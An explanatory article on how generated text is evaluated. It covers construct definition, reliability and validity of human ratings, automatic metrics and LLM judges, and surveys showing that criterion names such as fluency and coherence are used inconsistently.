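# Defining and documenting what is measured when generated text is evaluated

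## How generated text is evaluated, and what it means to measure quality

Natural language generation (NLG) is the production of new or altered text by a computer system, as in summarisation, translation, dialogue or reports written from data. People who build, buy or study these systems need to tell good text from bad, so they evaluate the output. The result is usually a number, such as an average rating or a percentage of overlap with a text that a person wrote. Every such number depends on decisions about what "good" means for that text and how to observe it.

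Developers of a system that condenses news articles into three sentences for a phone app may want to know whether a new version's summaries are good, or at least better than the old ones. Unlike an arithmetic test, a news article has no answer key. Two editors may summarise the same report of a police shooting quite differently, one opening with the death and the other with the inquiry that followed, and both may do the job well.

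The difficulty remains in translation, even though translation leaves a writer less freedom. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues noted in *BLEU* (2002) that a source sentence typically has many "perfect" translations, which differ in word choice and word order. They scored a human translator's version of about 40 news stories by its overlap with other people's translations, on a scale from 0 to 1. The same version scored 0.3468 against four translations and 0.2571 against two.

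Judging a summary requires more than the source text. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) takes up an older argument that a summary's usefulness depends on who will read it, for what purpose and when. For example, a summary that informs treatment in a hospital has to meet requirements that a summary of book reviews on an online forum does not.

### Three sources of scores

The developers can get scores for their summaries from people, from a formula or trained metric, or from another language model.

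In human rating, a person reads an article and its summary, then answers a question such as "How coherent is this summary, from 1 to 5?" Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reanalysed one benchmark containing such ratings, SummEval, in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*. For SummEval, 17 systems wrote a total of 1,700 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, and three experts rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

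An automatic metric is a formula or trained model that scores text without a human rater. Most common metrics compare the output with a reference text, an answer that a person wrote in advance. BLEU, which comes from translation, is based on the share of the output's words and short word sequences that also occur in a reference, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. Lin (2004) introduced ROUGE for summaries; its basic version instead measures the share of the reference's word sequences that also occur in the output. Perplexity doesn't require a reference. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a language model assigns to each successive word, so predictable text has low perplexity.

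An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to rate or compare generated texts. The developers might send it the article, the summary and the same question about coherence they would ask a person, then record the number it returns. Hospitals can use LLM judges too. According to the trade report *LLM Judges Align with Clinicians on Clinical Summaries*, a model using a validated rubric for clinical summaries produced ratings that agreed with physicians' ratings, faster and at lower cost.

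Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, connects the spread of LLM judges to a weakness of reference texts. Current systems sometimes write as well as people or better, and similarity to a human-written reference is then no longer a sensible target. Reiter adds that LLM judges work well in some cases and badly in others, and that many researchers use them without checking how well they work in the case at hand.

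### From a goal to a score

The developers follow the same steps whichever source they choose. Their goal is to pick the version that better serves readers who will never open the article. From that goal they identify a construct, a quality that they cannot observe directly and must infer from something observable. If they settle on coherence, they then need a definition of coherence for this purpose, an operationalisation (the procedure that turns the definition into observed scores) and the scores.

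Social scientists have worked on this route for decades, because democracy and social class are no easier to observe than coherence. The political scientists Adcock and Collier, in *Measurement Validity* (2002), gave it a form that later work on generated text has borrowed. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply it to generative AI. It has four levels:

- The *background concept* is everything that people mean by a word. For coherence that includes logical order, unity of topic, pronouns with a clear referent, absence of contradiction and probably more.
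- The *systematized concept* is the particular meaning that an investigator adopts, normally as an explicit definition. The developers might decide that a summary is coherent to the degree that a reader who has not seen the article can tell how each sentence relates to the one before.
- The *indicators* are the procedures that produce scores. The developers could ask three raters to mark every point where the connection between sentences breaks down, and then average the counts.
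- The *scores* are what the procedure yields: for example, 0.4 breaks per summary for the new version and 0.7 for the old.

Conceptualisation is the move from the first level to the second, and operationalisation is the move from the second to the third. Findings at a lower level can also lead to revisions at a higher one. If the raters mark a break at every quotation, the developers may realise that their definition never covered quotations and amend it. The two works differ in vocabulary, which can confuse readers. Wallach and colleagues reserve "indicator" for a variable named at the second level, such as the number of breaks, and use "measurement instrument" for the guidelines, raters and arithmetic that produce its value.

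Computer scientists met the same ideas through Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, who wrote about systems that score people, such as those that estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Their central notion is the measurement model, a statistical model that links an unobservable construct to things one can observe. Their simplest example is a person's height. Each reading with a ruler is the true height plus an error:

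ĥₙ = h + εₙ

The average of many readings approaches h if the errors scatter evenly around zero, but this assumption can fail. Jacobs and Wallach cite research on dating websites, where both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Averaging any number of such reports would leave the error in place. Ratings of summaries carry the same risk. If each rater's score is modeled as the summary's coherence plus an error, averaging over raters removes their individual lapses but not a preference for long summaries that they all share.

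The two frameworks fit together closely, as the table shows for the news summariser.

| Step | Adcock and Collier | Jacobs and Wallach | News summariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Outside the four levels | Outside the model | Serve readers who will not open the article |
| Construct | Background concept | Construct, perhaps with several rival understandings | Coherence in every sense of the word |
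| Definition | Systematized concept | The theoretical understanding adopted | A new reader can tell how each sentence relates to the last |
| Operationalisation | Indicators | Measurement model | Three raters mark breaks; average the counts |
| Score | Scores | Measurements | 0.4 breaks against 0.7 |

Adcock and Collier firmly separate disputes about what a concept means from questions of measurement, while Jacobs and Wallach treat those disputes as one of the things to examine when asking whether a measurement is valid. In practice, both recommend stating which meaning is being used before arguing about the numbers. If an editor objects that the new version's summaries bury the main event, and the developers reply that the summaries have few breaks between sentences, they are disagreeing about what to measure, so training the raters better will not resolve the disagreement.

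Writing the definition down as a separate step lets people without technical training challenge it, whereas they would struggle to challenge a classifier or an aggregation script, as Wallach and colleagues point out. An editor or a regular reader of the app could see that the definition above leaves out factual contradictions. Wallach and colleagues also say that machine-learning researchers often appear to jump from the background concept straight to the instrument. They give the example of two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, in which crowdworkers had only a loose definition and so had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. The scores therefore reflect an unplanned mixture of definitions.

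The four levels do not cover the choice of which outputs to score, which matters a good deal for generated text. Social scientists often start with a fixed set of cases, but the developers have to choose theirs. If they scored a hundred articles about football, they would learn little about how the system handles court reports.

### Reliability

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Classical test theory, which grew up around educational testing, writes an observed score X as a true score T plus a random error E, and defines the reliability coefficient as the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from variation in true scores:

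ρ² = σ²(T) / σ²(X) = 1 − σ²(E) / σ²(X)

Here the variation is across the systems under test. The coefficient ranges from 0, when differences between systems' scores are entirely random error, to 1, when they contain none. Because T and E are unobserved, investigators have to estimate the coefficient indirectly. Xiao and colleagues estimated it in two ways for 16 types of automatic metric on SummEval. They ran each metric twice on the same summaries and correlated the two sets of scores, which gives test-retest reliability. They also computed Cronbach's alpha, which is high when the systems rank similarly on different articles.

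Test-retest reliability and alpha detect different faults. A formula such as ROUGE returns the same number every time, so its test-retest reliability is perfect. LLM judges were less reliable, and some fell below .9, the conventional threshold for good reliability. A judge built on GPT-4 was more stable than the same judge built on GPT-3.5. Within the ROUGE family, the versions that match longer word sequences had lower alpha, which means their results depend more on which articles are in the test set. Averaging several runs can remedy an unstable judge, and adding articles can remedy a low alpha.

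A reliability coefficient also helps determine how large a difference between systems has to be before it deserves attention. For METEOR, another metric that compares outputs with references, the average scores of the 17 systems had a standard deviation of .38 and an alpha of .966. The expected random error in one system's score is therefore .38 × √(1 − .966), or about .07, and Xiao and colleagues conclude that a smaller gap between two systems is of limited interest. If anything, this threshold is lenient, because the gap between two scores includes the random error of both.

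None of this shows whether the score measures the right thing. Lin gives an example that could have come from the news app. The reference is "police killed the gunman", and the two outputs are "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of adjacent words, finds one of the reference's three pairs ("the gunman") in each output. Both therefore score one third on every run, although the second reverses who killed whom. Lin used the example to argue for ROUGE-L, which rewards words that appear in the same order as in the reference and gives the two outputs 0.75 and 0.5. ROUGE-L scores the correct output higher here, but that does not make ROUGE a general measure of accuracy. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) describes a study of 100 news articles in which ROUGE had no significant correlation with human ratings of relevance,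 faithfulness to the source or linguistic quality.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which scores can be interpreted as measuring the construct they are said to measure. Jacobs and Wallach stress that it is a matter of degree, and that investigators can support it with several kinds of evidence but never finish proving it. It also applies only to a particular use of the scores in a particular setting, so a coherence rating that works well for a news app would need to be checked again before a hospital relied on it.

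*Content validity* is how well the procedure matches the definition. The developers defined coherence as a new reader's ability to connect each sentence with the last. If the raters have just read the full article, they will fill the gaps from memory and mark too few breaks, so the procedure won't fully measure coherence as defined. The method of combining scores also has to match the definition. Suppose the developers also score accuracy, and they define a summary as unusable if it contains one false statement. Averaging over sentences would let two true sentences offset a false one, which would contradict the definition even if every individual judgement were right.

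*Convergent validity* is the extent to which scores agree with other measurements of the same construct. In SummEval, the three experts largely agreed on coherence, with correlations between them of .69 to .81 on Kendall's τ, which compares rankings and reaches 1 when two rankings are identical. They agreed less on fluency, at .40 to .63. The strength of convergent evidence depends on the quality of the other measurement. Jacobs and Wallach note that scores for the risk of reoffending would probably correlate with one another simply because they all treat arrests as a stand-in for crimes. Two metrics that both count words shared with a reference could likewise agree only because they use a similar method.

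*Discriminant validity* is the complementary requirement that scores for one construct should not track scores for a different construct more closely than the two are really related. The SummEval ratings look weaker on this requirement. An individual expert's ratings of coherence and relevance correlated at .65 to .71, nearly as high as the agreement between different experts on coherence. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been rating one underlying characteristic under two names. However, a statistical model with four separate factors fit the data well, so the criteria had not merged completely. The correlation could also reflect a real relationship, since a system that selects the right facts may also be better at connecting them.

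The LLM judge did less well. G-Eval, running on GPT-4 with a prompt written for coherence, correlated at .65 with the experts' coherence ratings and at .75 with both their fluency and their relevance ratings. With only 17 systems to rank, a difference of .10 amounts to about seven of the 136 possible pairs changing order, which is too few to conclude that the prompt measures fluency better than coherence. But these figures don't justify calling the result a coherence score in particular. If the news developers used it to choose a version, they might be choosing the more fluent one.

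*Consequential validity* concerns what happens when people use the scores. Jacobs and Wallach describe school districts that encouraged teachers to teach to the test by judging them on their pupils' test results. The developers could create a similar incentive for themselves if they tune each release to reduce the number of breaks between sentences. The easiest way to do that is to drop any fact that is awkward to connect, and readers who rely on the summary won't know what is missing.

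Jacobs and Wallach list three further kinds of evidence. Face validity is whether the scores look plausible. Predictive validity is whether they predict something related but separate, such as how well readers of a summary can answer questions about the article. Hypothesis validity is whether they agree with what is already known about the construct. For instance, a coherence score should fall when someone shuffles the sentences.

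### How human ratings became the yardstick

For historical reasons, correlation with human ratings has displaced other kinds of evidence for automatic metrics. In 1990, by Reiter's count, none of the 25 papers at the International NLG conference contained a structured quantitative test; they argued for their systems on linguistic or engineering grounds. Experiments later became normal, but human evaluation was slow. Lin estimated that even a simple manual evaluation for the Document Understanding Conference, a large shared summarisation exercise, would take over 3,000 hours of human effort. Papineni and colleagues complained that human evaluation of translations could take months, while developers changed their systems daily. They offered BLEU as an "understudy" to human judges, and the U in both BLEU and ROUGE stands for that word. The natural test of such a metric was how closely its scores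 matched the judges' ratings. By 2010, Reiter recalls, the two metrics were effectively standard in translation and summarisation, and human evaluation had become unusual at the main computational linguistics conferences, although NLG specialists still insisted on it.

Meta-evaluation tests an evaluation method, usually by correlating its scores with human ratings. The correlation between two sets of scores cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the human ratings have a reliability of .64, even a flawless metric can correlate with them at no more than .80. A low correlation may therefore be due to unreliable human ratings as much as to a bad metric.

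A high correlation with human ratings also needs careful interpretation, because the ratings themselves come from a measurement process. Papineni and colleagues had two groups of ten people rate translations from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), and reported correlations with BLEU of 0.99 and 0.96, based on five sets of translations, three by machines and two by people. The 0.99 came from a group of English speakers who judged only how readable and fluent each translation was. Lin's comparison used assessors' records of how much of a single human-written summary each system's summary covered. Both papers describe their results as correlation with human judgments, although the ratings behind the 0.99 represent fluency and those in Lin's comparison represent coverage of content.

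## The same criterion name for different qualities

A quality criterion is the specific aspect of output quality that an evaluation sets out to assess, whatever it is called. In NLG research, teams often use the same criterion name but ask their raters about different things. Readers usually compare papers by the name, so if two papers report fluency, most readers will conclude that the system with the higher score writes more fluently. That follows only if both teams asked their raters about the same thing.

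### Twenty years of human evaluation

Most of the evidence comes from Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*. They started with all 578 papers published between 2000 and 2019 at the International NLG conference and its European counterpart, which merged in 2016. They skimmed the section headings and searched the files for "human", "subject" and "eval", which left 217 papers that probably contained a human evaluation, and a full reading confirmed 165 of them. To count, a paper had to assess outputs against some criterion, stated or implied, either by asking people for a judgement or by measuring what people did with the text, such as how well they completed a task. The sample represents the work of NLG specialists well, but it leaves out the many NLG papers published at larger conferences.

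Nine of the authors annotated each evaluation for 16 attributes:

- Four describe the system: its language, input, output and task.
- Four describe the criterion: its name as printed, its definition as printed, the annotator's paraphrase of what the researchers really assessed, and a normalised name.
- Eight describe how the researchers obtained scores: the form of the response (a direct rating or a ranking, for instance), the question as printed, a paraphrase of the question if the paper did not print it, the type of data, the type of rating scale, the scale's size, its range of values and any statistics computed from the responses.

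The annotators made the papers comparable by pooling the definitions and questions, grouping those that seemed to describe the same quality, and giving each group a single normalised name. The 165 papers contained 478 evaluations, each of a single criterion, and used 204 different names for the criteria. After the grouping, 71 distinct criteria remained.

The annotators found no definition of the criterion for 279 of the 478 evaluations (58%), and no elicitation prompt (the exact question or instruction that a rater answers) for 311 (65%). For 98 (21%), the paper did not name the criterion. In such cases, the annotators inferred the criterion from the rest of the paper.

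Papers also used the same name for different criteria, a problem that a list of synonyms would not fix. Howcroft and colleagues found 15 meanings for "fluency", 10 for "readability" and 8 for "coherence". Some papers that reported fluency had in effect measured readability, and vice versa. Fluency was among the most common names in the papers, but when the annotators sorted evaluations by what they assessed, it ranked joint seventh, with 17 evaluations. Grammaticality and usefulness for a task ranked joint first, with 39 each.

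Of the 15 meanings, seven are single criteria and eight are combinations, such as grammaticality together with readability. The published list includes one combination twice, so it contains only 14 different entries. Several entries are broad categories, such as "goodness of outputs in their own right", which the annotators used when a paper was too vague for anything narrower. A vague account of fluency does not necessarily conflict with a precise one. A popular name also has more chances to be given different meanings than a rare one, so the figures don't establish that fluency is a vaguer idea than coherence.

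### Conflicting definitions

*Disentangling the Properties of Human Evaluation Methods*, by Belz, Mille and Howcroft, cites three papers from 2020 that all reported fluency but described it differently. Yu and colleagues described it only as "judging the question fluency", which adds nothing to the name. Van de Cruys asked whether a generated poem was "grammatical and syntactically well-formed". This is narrower than fluency as most people understand it, because a sentence can be grammatical and still read awkwardly. Pan and colleagues asked whether a question "follows the grammar and accords with the correct logic". This measures at least two things, since a grammatical question can be illogical.

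Definitions of coherence are less consistent. Van de Cruys used the term for whether a poem was "thematically structured". Chai and Wan, who generated series of questions, used it for whether each question fitted the previous ones. Barros and colleagues used it for how much meaning a single sentence had, from none to full. Juraska and colleagues defined the coherence of a conversation as its "grammaticality and fluency". None of these matches the news developers' definition, which concerned the links between sentences.

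Some definitions are also circular. Zang and Wan explained readability in terms of fluency and coherence, while Murray and colleagues wrote that coherence "concerns coherence and readability". Belz and colleagues say they picked their examples for readability and coherence at random, not for how widely the examples varied.

Papers also use different names for the same criterion, which is harder to spot because nothing prompts a reader to look for it. Wubben and colleagues defined fluency as the extent to which a sentence is "in proper, grammatical English", and Harrison and Walker defined grammaticality in much the same way. Belz and colleagues also found four papers that defined a criterion as how useful the text was for completing a task, but called it "dialogue efficiency", "usefulness", "task completion" and "productivity", so someone searching for results on usefulness would find only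 one of the four.

Their third group is more debatable. They treat "faithfulness", "content similarity" and "content preservation" as one criterion, the overlap in content between output and input. But Wang and colleagues, who used "faithfulness", required a sentence to contain only information that the input table supports, whereas Cao and colleagues, who used "content similarity", asked how much of the original content survived. A system that keeps every fact and invents one more violates the first definition but fully satisfies a literal reading of the second. Whether these are one criterion or two depends on how finely one distinguishes criteria.

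### How a definition can decide the winner

The definition of a criterion can determine which system scores higher. In a constructed example, two systems each produce 100 outputs. Of System A's outputs, 95 are grammatical and 70 are coherent. Of System B's, 85 are grammatical and 90 are coherent. Two research teams evaluate these outputs without error, and both report "fluency". If one team defines fluency as grammaticality and the other as coherence, the first will rank System A higher and the second will rank System B higher.

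| What "fluency" means | System A | System B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | 95 | 85 | A |
| Average of grammaticality and coherence | 82.5 | 87.5 | B |
| Outputs that are both grammatical and coherent | 65 to 70 | 75 to 85 | B |

The last row gives ranges because the totals don't show which outputs have which fault. At most 70 of A's outputs can be both grammatical and coherent, and at least 65 must be, since there are only 35 faults in total. This row is closest to Pan and colleagues' definition.

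More generally, suppose grammaticality gets a weight *w* and coherence gets the rest. System A then scores 70 + 25*w* and System B scores 90 − 5*w*, so they tie when *w* is two thirds. A team that gives grammaticality more weight than that will prefer A, and a team that gives it less will prefer B. If the papers report only "fluency", two correct results will seem to contradict each other.

Researchers sometimes leave this weighting to the raters without realising it. Howcroft and colleagues found fifty elicitation prompts that covered two or more criteria at once, with an average of 2.48 and a maximum of four. This is a sizeable number, since only 167 of the 478 evaluations came with a printed prompt. Their example is a fluency question about how grammatical and readable a text is. The most common identifiable pairing was grammaticality with the general goodness of the text, which occurred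 six times, while grammaticality was paired with fluency four times.

Such prompts add variation because raters can agree about a text and still answer differently. Suppose two raters both consider a summary perfectly grammatical (5 out of 5) but rather incoherent (2 out of 5). If the first gives grammar 80% of the weight, their single score is 4.4. If the second gives coherence 80%, their score is 2.6. This disagreement would look like careless rating, but training the raters to spot errors better would not remove it.

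Averaging over many raters would give a stable number, but it would depend on who was in the group. A group that cared mostly about grammar would favour system A above, and another group answering the same prompt would favour B. Howcroft and colleagues repeat a recommendation from van der Lee and colleagues (2019) to measure complex criteria with several questions instead of one. Researchers still have to combine the answers, but they choose the weights themselves and can report them.

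### Different names, nearly identical ratings

Ratings of different criteria can correlate almost perfectly, even when researchers ask about each criterion separately. According to Belz and colleagues, NLG papers often report correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 between ratings of criteria that seem very different, such as readability and similarity in meaning. Some of these figures come from experiments in which researchers collected the two ratings separately to stop raters from confusing the criteria.

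The SummEval ratings of coherence and relevance raised the same problem on a smaller scale, and the same two explanations are possible here. Raters may form an overall impression of a text and rate both criteria by it. Belz and colleagues suspect something like this, and doubt that the difference between, say, fluency and clarity is as obvious to raters as researchers assume. Collecting the ratings separately prevents raters from copying a score from one question to the next, but they may still understand both questions as asking whether the text is good.

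The other explanation is that systems that are better on one criterion really are better on the other. A shared task may include a few strong systems and a few weak ones, and the weak ones may write clumsy sentences that also get the meaning wrong. The systems' average scores on the two criteria would then correlate almost perfectly, even if every rater kept the criteria strictly apart. Height and weight are closely correlated in children aged two to twelve for a similar reason, although they are different quantities.

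The size of the correlations is a clue, but not a decisive one. Reliability limits how high a correlation can be, so if the errors are independent, a correlation of .99 requires both sets of ratings to have a reliability of at least .98. Average scores can be that reliable when the systems differ widely in quality and each has many ratings. If the systems are close in quality or have few ratings, a more likely explanation is that the errors are shared, with a rater who happened to like a text scoring it higher on both questions.

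In at least one study, ratings of two qualities differed. Belz and Reiter (2006) had people rate the fluency and accuracy of computer-generated weather forecasts, and every automatic metric they tried correlated highly with the fluency ratings but not with the accuracy ratings. If the raters had given their overall impression twice, the metrics should have correlated about equally well with both. Very noisy accuracy ratings could have produced the same pattern, so the result only suggests that the raters distinguished the two qualities.

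Researchers could test directly whether raters separate the criteria by using texts made to be good on one and poor on another, such as a well-written output with one number changed. Ratings of meaning should fall and ratings of readability should stay the same. If both fall, the raters are not separating the criteria.

The separate names add little until someone runs such a test on the prompts in question. If readability and meaning ratings correlate at .97, a metric that correlates at .90 with readability ratings must correlate at .77 or more with meaning ratings. As with G-Eval's coherence prompt, the correlations would give little reason to name the metric after one criterion rather than the other.

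### How firm the survey's numbers are

Howcroft and colleagues checked whether their own annotators agreed with each other, and on the normalised criterion they mostly did not. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement that annotators actually show with the disagreement one would expect if they had assigned labels by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

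An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because annotators could assign several criteria to one evaluation, the survey allowed for partial disagreement. If one annotator chose fluency and grammaticality and another chose only grammaticality, this counted as half a disagreement because they shared one of the two labels.

In the second of two tests, the nine annotators working alone reached an alpha of 0.12 on the normalised criterion. Annotators working in pairs, who had to settle on a joint answer, reached 0.19, and the five individuals who agreed best with everyone else reached 0.25. Even those five disagreed three quarters as much as they would have by chance. They were not careless in general, since they reached 0.71 on what task the system performed and 0.73 on what type of data the raters' responses were.

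The survey gives three reasons for the low figures. Papers often did not make clear what the researchers had assessed. Annotators had trouble separating the criterion from how the researchers assessed it, a distinction that Belz and colleagues turned into a classification system. Annotators also sometimes split a single name into several criteria, which makes full agreement harder to reach. The first reason is itself a finding. If nine specialists with written guidelines cannot agree on what a paper measured, an ordinary reader is unlikely to do better in less than the 25 to 30 minutes the specialists needed per paper.

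Each round of the agreement test used only ten papers, all from a 2020 conference outside the survey's sample. The researchers then revised the guidelines again and used the new version for all 165 papers, but did not retest agreement. The final annotations may therefore be better than 0.25 suggests, but no one has measured by how much.

Alpha measures agreement on how evaluations were assigned to criteria, not on how many criteria there are. But the list of 71 came from the same kind of judgement, so a different team could well have ended up with 50 or 100. The count of 15 meanings for fluency is more vulnerable to annotator disagreement. If two papers used the word in the same vague sense, and one annotator assigned it to fluency while another assigned it to goodness of form, the survey would count two meanings instead of one. Some of the 15 probably arose this way.

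Later work by the same group supports the doubt about the figure of 71. Belz, Mille and Thomson expanded the list to cover automatic metrics and language tasks other than generation, so some growth was to be expected. They report 114 criteria in *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations* (2025) and 111 in the extended version, *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (2025), although both draw on the same three surveys. The newer list also separates the absence of additions from consistency with the input, which the earlier list did not do when it grouped "faithfulness" with "content preservation".

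The broader finding does not depend on the exact counts, because anyone can see that the printed definitions of coherence conflict. Liang and Li (2021), in *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots*, reached a similar result with a mostly different sample of 105 chatbot papers from six conferences between 2016 and 2020, only five of them from the International NLG conference. They found more than 27 criteria. Liang and Li judged that nearly half of the papers that reported fluency had actually assessed grammaticality or naturalness, and that half of those that reported coherence had assessed relevance, consistency or whether the chatbot kept to the context. Like the earlier counts, these proportions depend on two people's judgement of what each word ought to mean, though a different pair made the judgements.

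### Whether the confusion has persisted

In 2024, *QCET*, by Belz, Mille and colleagues, who also produced the expanded list, reported that researchers were still using widely differing names and definitions. It also acknowledged that the group's original list of normalised criteria had been unwieldy and hard to learn. For the 2025 papers, the group examined 120 randomly chosen papers from 2022 to 2024, which contained 455 evaluations, and needed only 19 new criteria to describe them. This suggests that researchers are mostly assessing familiar qualities. The sample is weaker evidence about names, because neither 2025 paper reports how often names and criteria failed to match in it, and both illustrate the confusion over fluency with the three 2020 definitions quoted above.

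The largest recent survey, *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026), used language models to extract information from 14,171 conference papers published between 2020 and 2025, and collected 7,418 different strings that researchers had used as criterion names. The difference from the earlier count of 204 does not show that the problem has grown 36-fold, because the sample is far larger and the strings include trivial variants, such as "fluency" with and without a capital letter.

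Yang and colleagues then had a language model sort the strings into an extended version of the 2024 taxonomy. Two people who checked 155 of the results gave them average marks of 4.45 and 4.81 out of 5. However, the model was given only the names, without definitions, so a paper that reported fluency would still count as a fluency paper even if its raters were asked about grammar. The sorting can also go wrong when a name is ambiguous. For example, "factual consistency" ended up mainly under factual truth, although many summarisation researchers use the phrase for agreement with the source article, which may itself be wrong.

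The main results in *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) come from human readings of 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate longer generated texts. Of these papers, 98% named the qualities they evaluated. That looks like progress from the 2020 survey, where 21% of evaluations did not name the quality, although the older figure counts evaluations instead of papers and comes from different conferences. Definitions and instructions have not improved as much. Only about half of the papers included guidelines for the raters, even though Mei and colleagues counted any information at all, and only a quarter used earlier work to justify their choice of qualities.

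Mei and colleagues did not check whether papers that used the same criterion name measured the same thing, but they conclude that the variety of approaches makes it difficult to tell. At the rate they found, if a reader picks two of these papers at random to compare what the raters were told, both will include guidelines only about a quarter of the time.

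## What practitioners leave unstated when they evaluate

When a paper doesn't make clear what its raters judged, one can ask the people who ran the evaluation. Zhou, Blodgett and colleagues (2022) did this on a larger scale in *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation*, asking practitioners (people who build or study NLG systems) about the goals, assumptions and constraints behind their evaluations.

Papers are a poor source of information about unstated evaluation choices. They list the metrics that researchers kept, but seldom those they tried and dropped. A paper may compare three systems without mentioning seven earlier versions that someone discarded after reading a page of output. Researchers also leave out choices they do not notice making, such as assuming that good English text is in standard English. A larger sample of papers does not solve this problem. Yang and colleagues covered more than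 14,000, but their language model could extract only what was in the papers.

### Interviews and a survey

Zhou and colleagues first interviewed 18 practitioners from 12 organisations. The interviews were semi-structured, following a list of topics but leaving room for follow-up questions. The researchers then coded the interviews, labelling passages by theme so that they could trace the same idea from one person to another. The interviews informed a survey, which 61 practitioners answered. An interview can reveal an assumption and the reasoning behind it, and the survey gives a rough idea of how many people share it.

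The figures are rough because the sample was small and not random. Even a random sample of 61 respondents would leave a result near 50% uncertain by 12 or 13 percentage points either way. This was a snowball sample, in which people pass the invitation on to others they know. Colleagues tend to share habits, so the true uncertainty is larger, though no formula gives its size. Most participants worked mainly on English, which matters much more for questions about grammar and voice than for questions about metrics.

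### Goals, criteria and metrics

Some practitioners evaluate without a particular user or setting in mind. For example, the news developers might score summaries for coherence before deciding whether their readers are commuters or financial analysts. The scores would then depend on whichever reader the raters happened to imagine.

The choice of reader can reverse an evaluation's result. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) had language models compare two systems' answers to the same programming problems on behalf of different users. When the systems were GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, the same system won 3% of the comparisons made for a beginner and 91% of those made for an advanced programmer. Because language models played the users, part of this difference may come from a caricature of what beginners want. Reiter describes a 2026 medical study in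 which language models handled health scenarios well when they received the scenario directly or talked to a simulated user, but did much worse when they talked to real people, who often explained themselves confusingly.

The interviews also revealed the confusion between criteria that Howcroft and colleagues had found in print, in one case within a single team. van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on language models. One of them had called a meeting to settle terms and discovered that colleagues "were all talking about completely different things". The designers and product managers meant the user's experience, while the engineers meant something else. The group settled on the option that people "were rejecting the least", which was groundedness, or whether the customer's documents support an answer. Someone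 who later reads that the product scored well on groundedness cannot tell that the team chose this criterion as a compromise.

Practitioners can also confuse a criterion with the metric for it. When Zhou and colleagues asked about quality goals, one interviewee talked about perplexity. Predictable text has low perplexity, but hardly anyone wants predictable text for its own sake. A weather report that repeats "it will be cloudy" ten times has low perplexity and would irritate readers. The interviewee presumably used perplexity as a proxy for something else, perhaps fluency. If practitioners state only the metric, nobody can assess its construct validity, which is how well it measures the intended criterion.

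van der Maden and colleagues found the same confusion in 2025, although 14 of their 19 interviewees also described efforts to turn loose words into something testable. One had replaced "useful" with "saves money or improves quality", which is more concrete but still covers two things. Vocabulary is unsettled among researchers too: van der Maden and colleagues themselves use "criterion" for a pass mark, such as a minimum score.

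In the 2022 survey, 57% of respondents used metrics borrowed from other tasks. Evidence that a metric works for one task may not apply to another. Measuring overlap with reference texts makes some sense in translation, where the source sentence limits what a good output can say. It makes less sense in conversation, where "Yes, at eight" and "Sorry, we're fully booked" can both be good replies to the same question but share no words.

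*Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024) reports something similar at Microsoft, where 182 people answered the part of the survey about language models. Of those who responded on this point, 31.2% said that teams rely on common metrics without considering whether they fit the use case, and 46.5% said that teams choose metrics ad hoc. Published papers seldom help the reader judge the fit. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues, 2024) found no stated reason for 76.9% of the metrics used in papers from 2023.

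Practitioners who distrust every available metric often respond by using more of them. In the survey, 54% approved of using as many metrics as possible, which Zhou and colleagues call the "kitchen sink" approach. One interviewee said the field was in an "in-between phase of just using everything they can find".

There is a reasonable case for this. Metrics fail in different ways, so a system that does well on several is less likely to have exploited the weakness of one. The protection is smaller than the number of metrics suggests, however, because their errors overlap. If *k* metrics have equally large errors that correlate at ρ, the error variance of their average, as a share of a single metric's, is:

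ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*

With five metrics and a correlation of .8, this comes to .84, so the four extra metrics remove only 16% of the error variance.

Testing many metrics also makes a chance finding more likely. If two systems are equally good and a team tests ten independent metrics at the usual 5% level, it has about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. The chance is lower when the metrics overlap, but a team that never said which metric mattered most can still emphasise whichever came out best. The survey did not establish how often this happens.

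The product teams in van der Maden and colleagues' study used fewer metrics. One practitioner chose measures "that I can actively do something to improve". Another reported a single score because managers could follow one number even if they didn't know how it was calculated. These reasons make sense for a business, but they concern convenience and persuasion. A reader who saw only the score might assume the team chose it as the best measure of quality.

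### Automatic scores that decide what people see

Human ratings are expensive, so teams often use a cheap automatic score to choose which models people will rate, and models that score too low get no human ratings. Among the survey respondents who crowdsource ratings, 47% do this.

Suppose the news developers have ten versions of their summariser and can afford ratings for three. They choose the three with the highest ROUGE scores and ask people to rate coherence. A version that reports the facts accurately but in different words from the references may score poorly on ROUGE and never be rated, even if readers would have preferred it. The developers would then publish the result as "best coherence in human evaluation", although people rated only the three versions whose wording overlapped most with the references.

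An undisclosed gate also distorts meta-evaluation. Suppose that across all candidates the metric correlates with human ratings at *r*, and that its scores vary less among the survivors than among all candidates, by a factor *u*. If the relationship is linear and equally noisy throughout, the correlation among the survivors is:

*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

A metric with a correlation of .80 across all ten versions would have a correlation of about .55 across the versions that passed the gate, if those versions had half the spread. Researchers who didn't know about the gate would conclude that the metric was much worse than it is.

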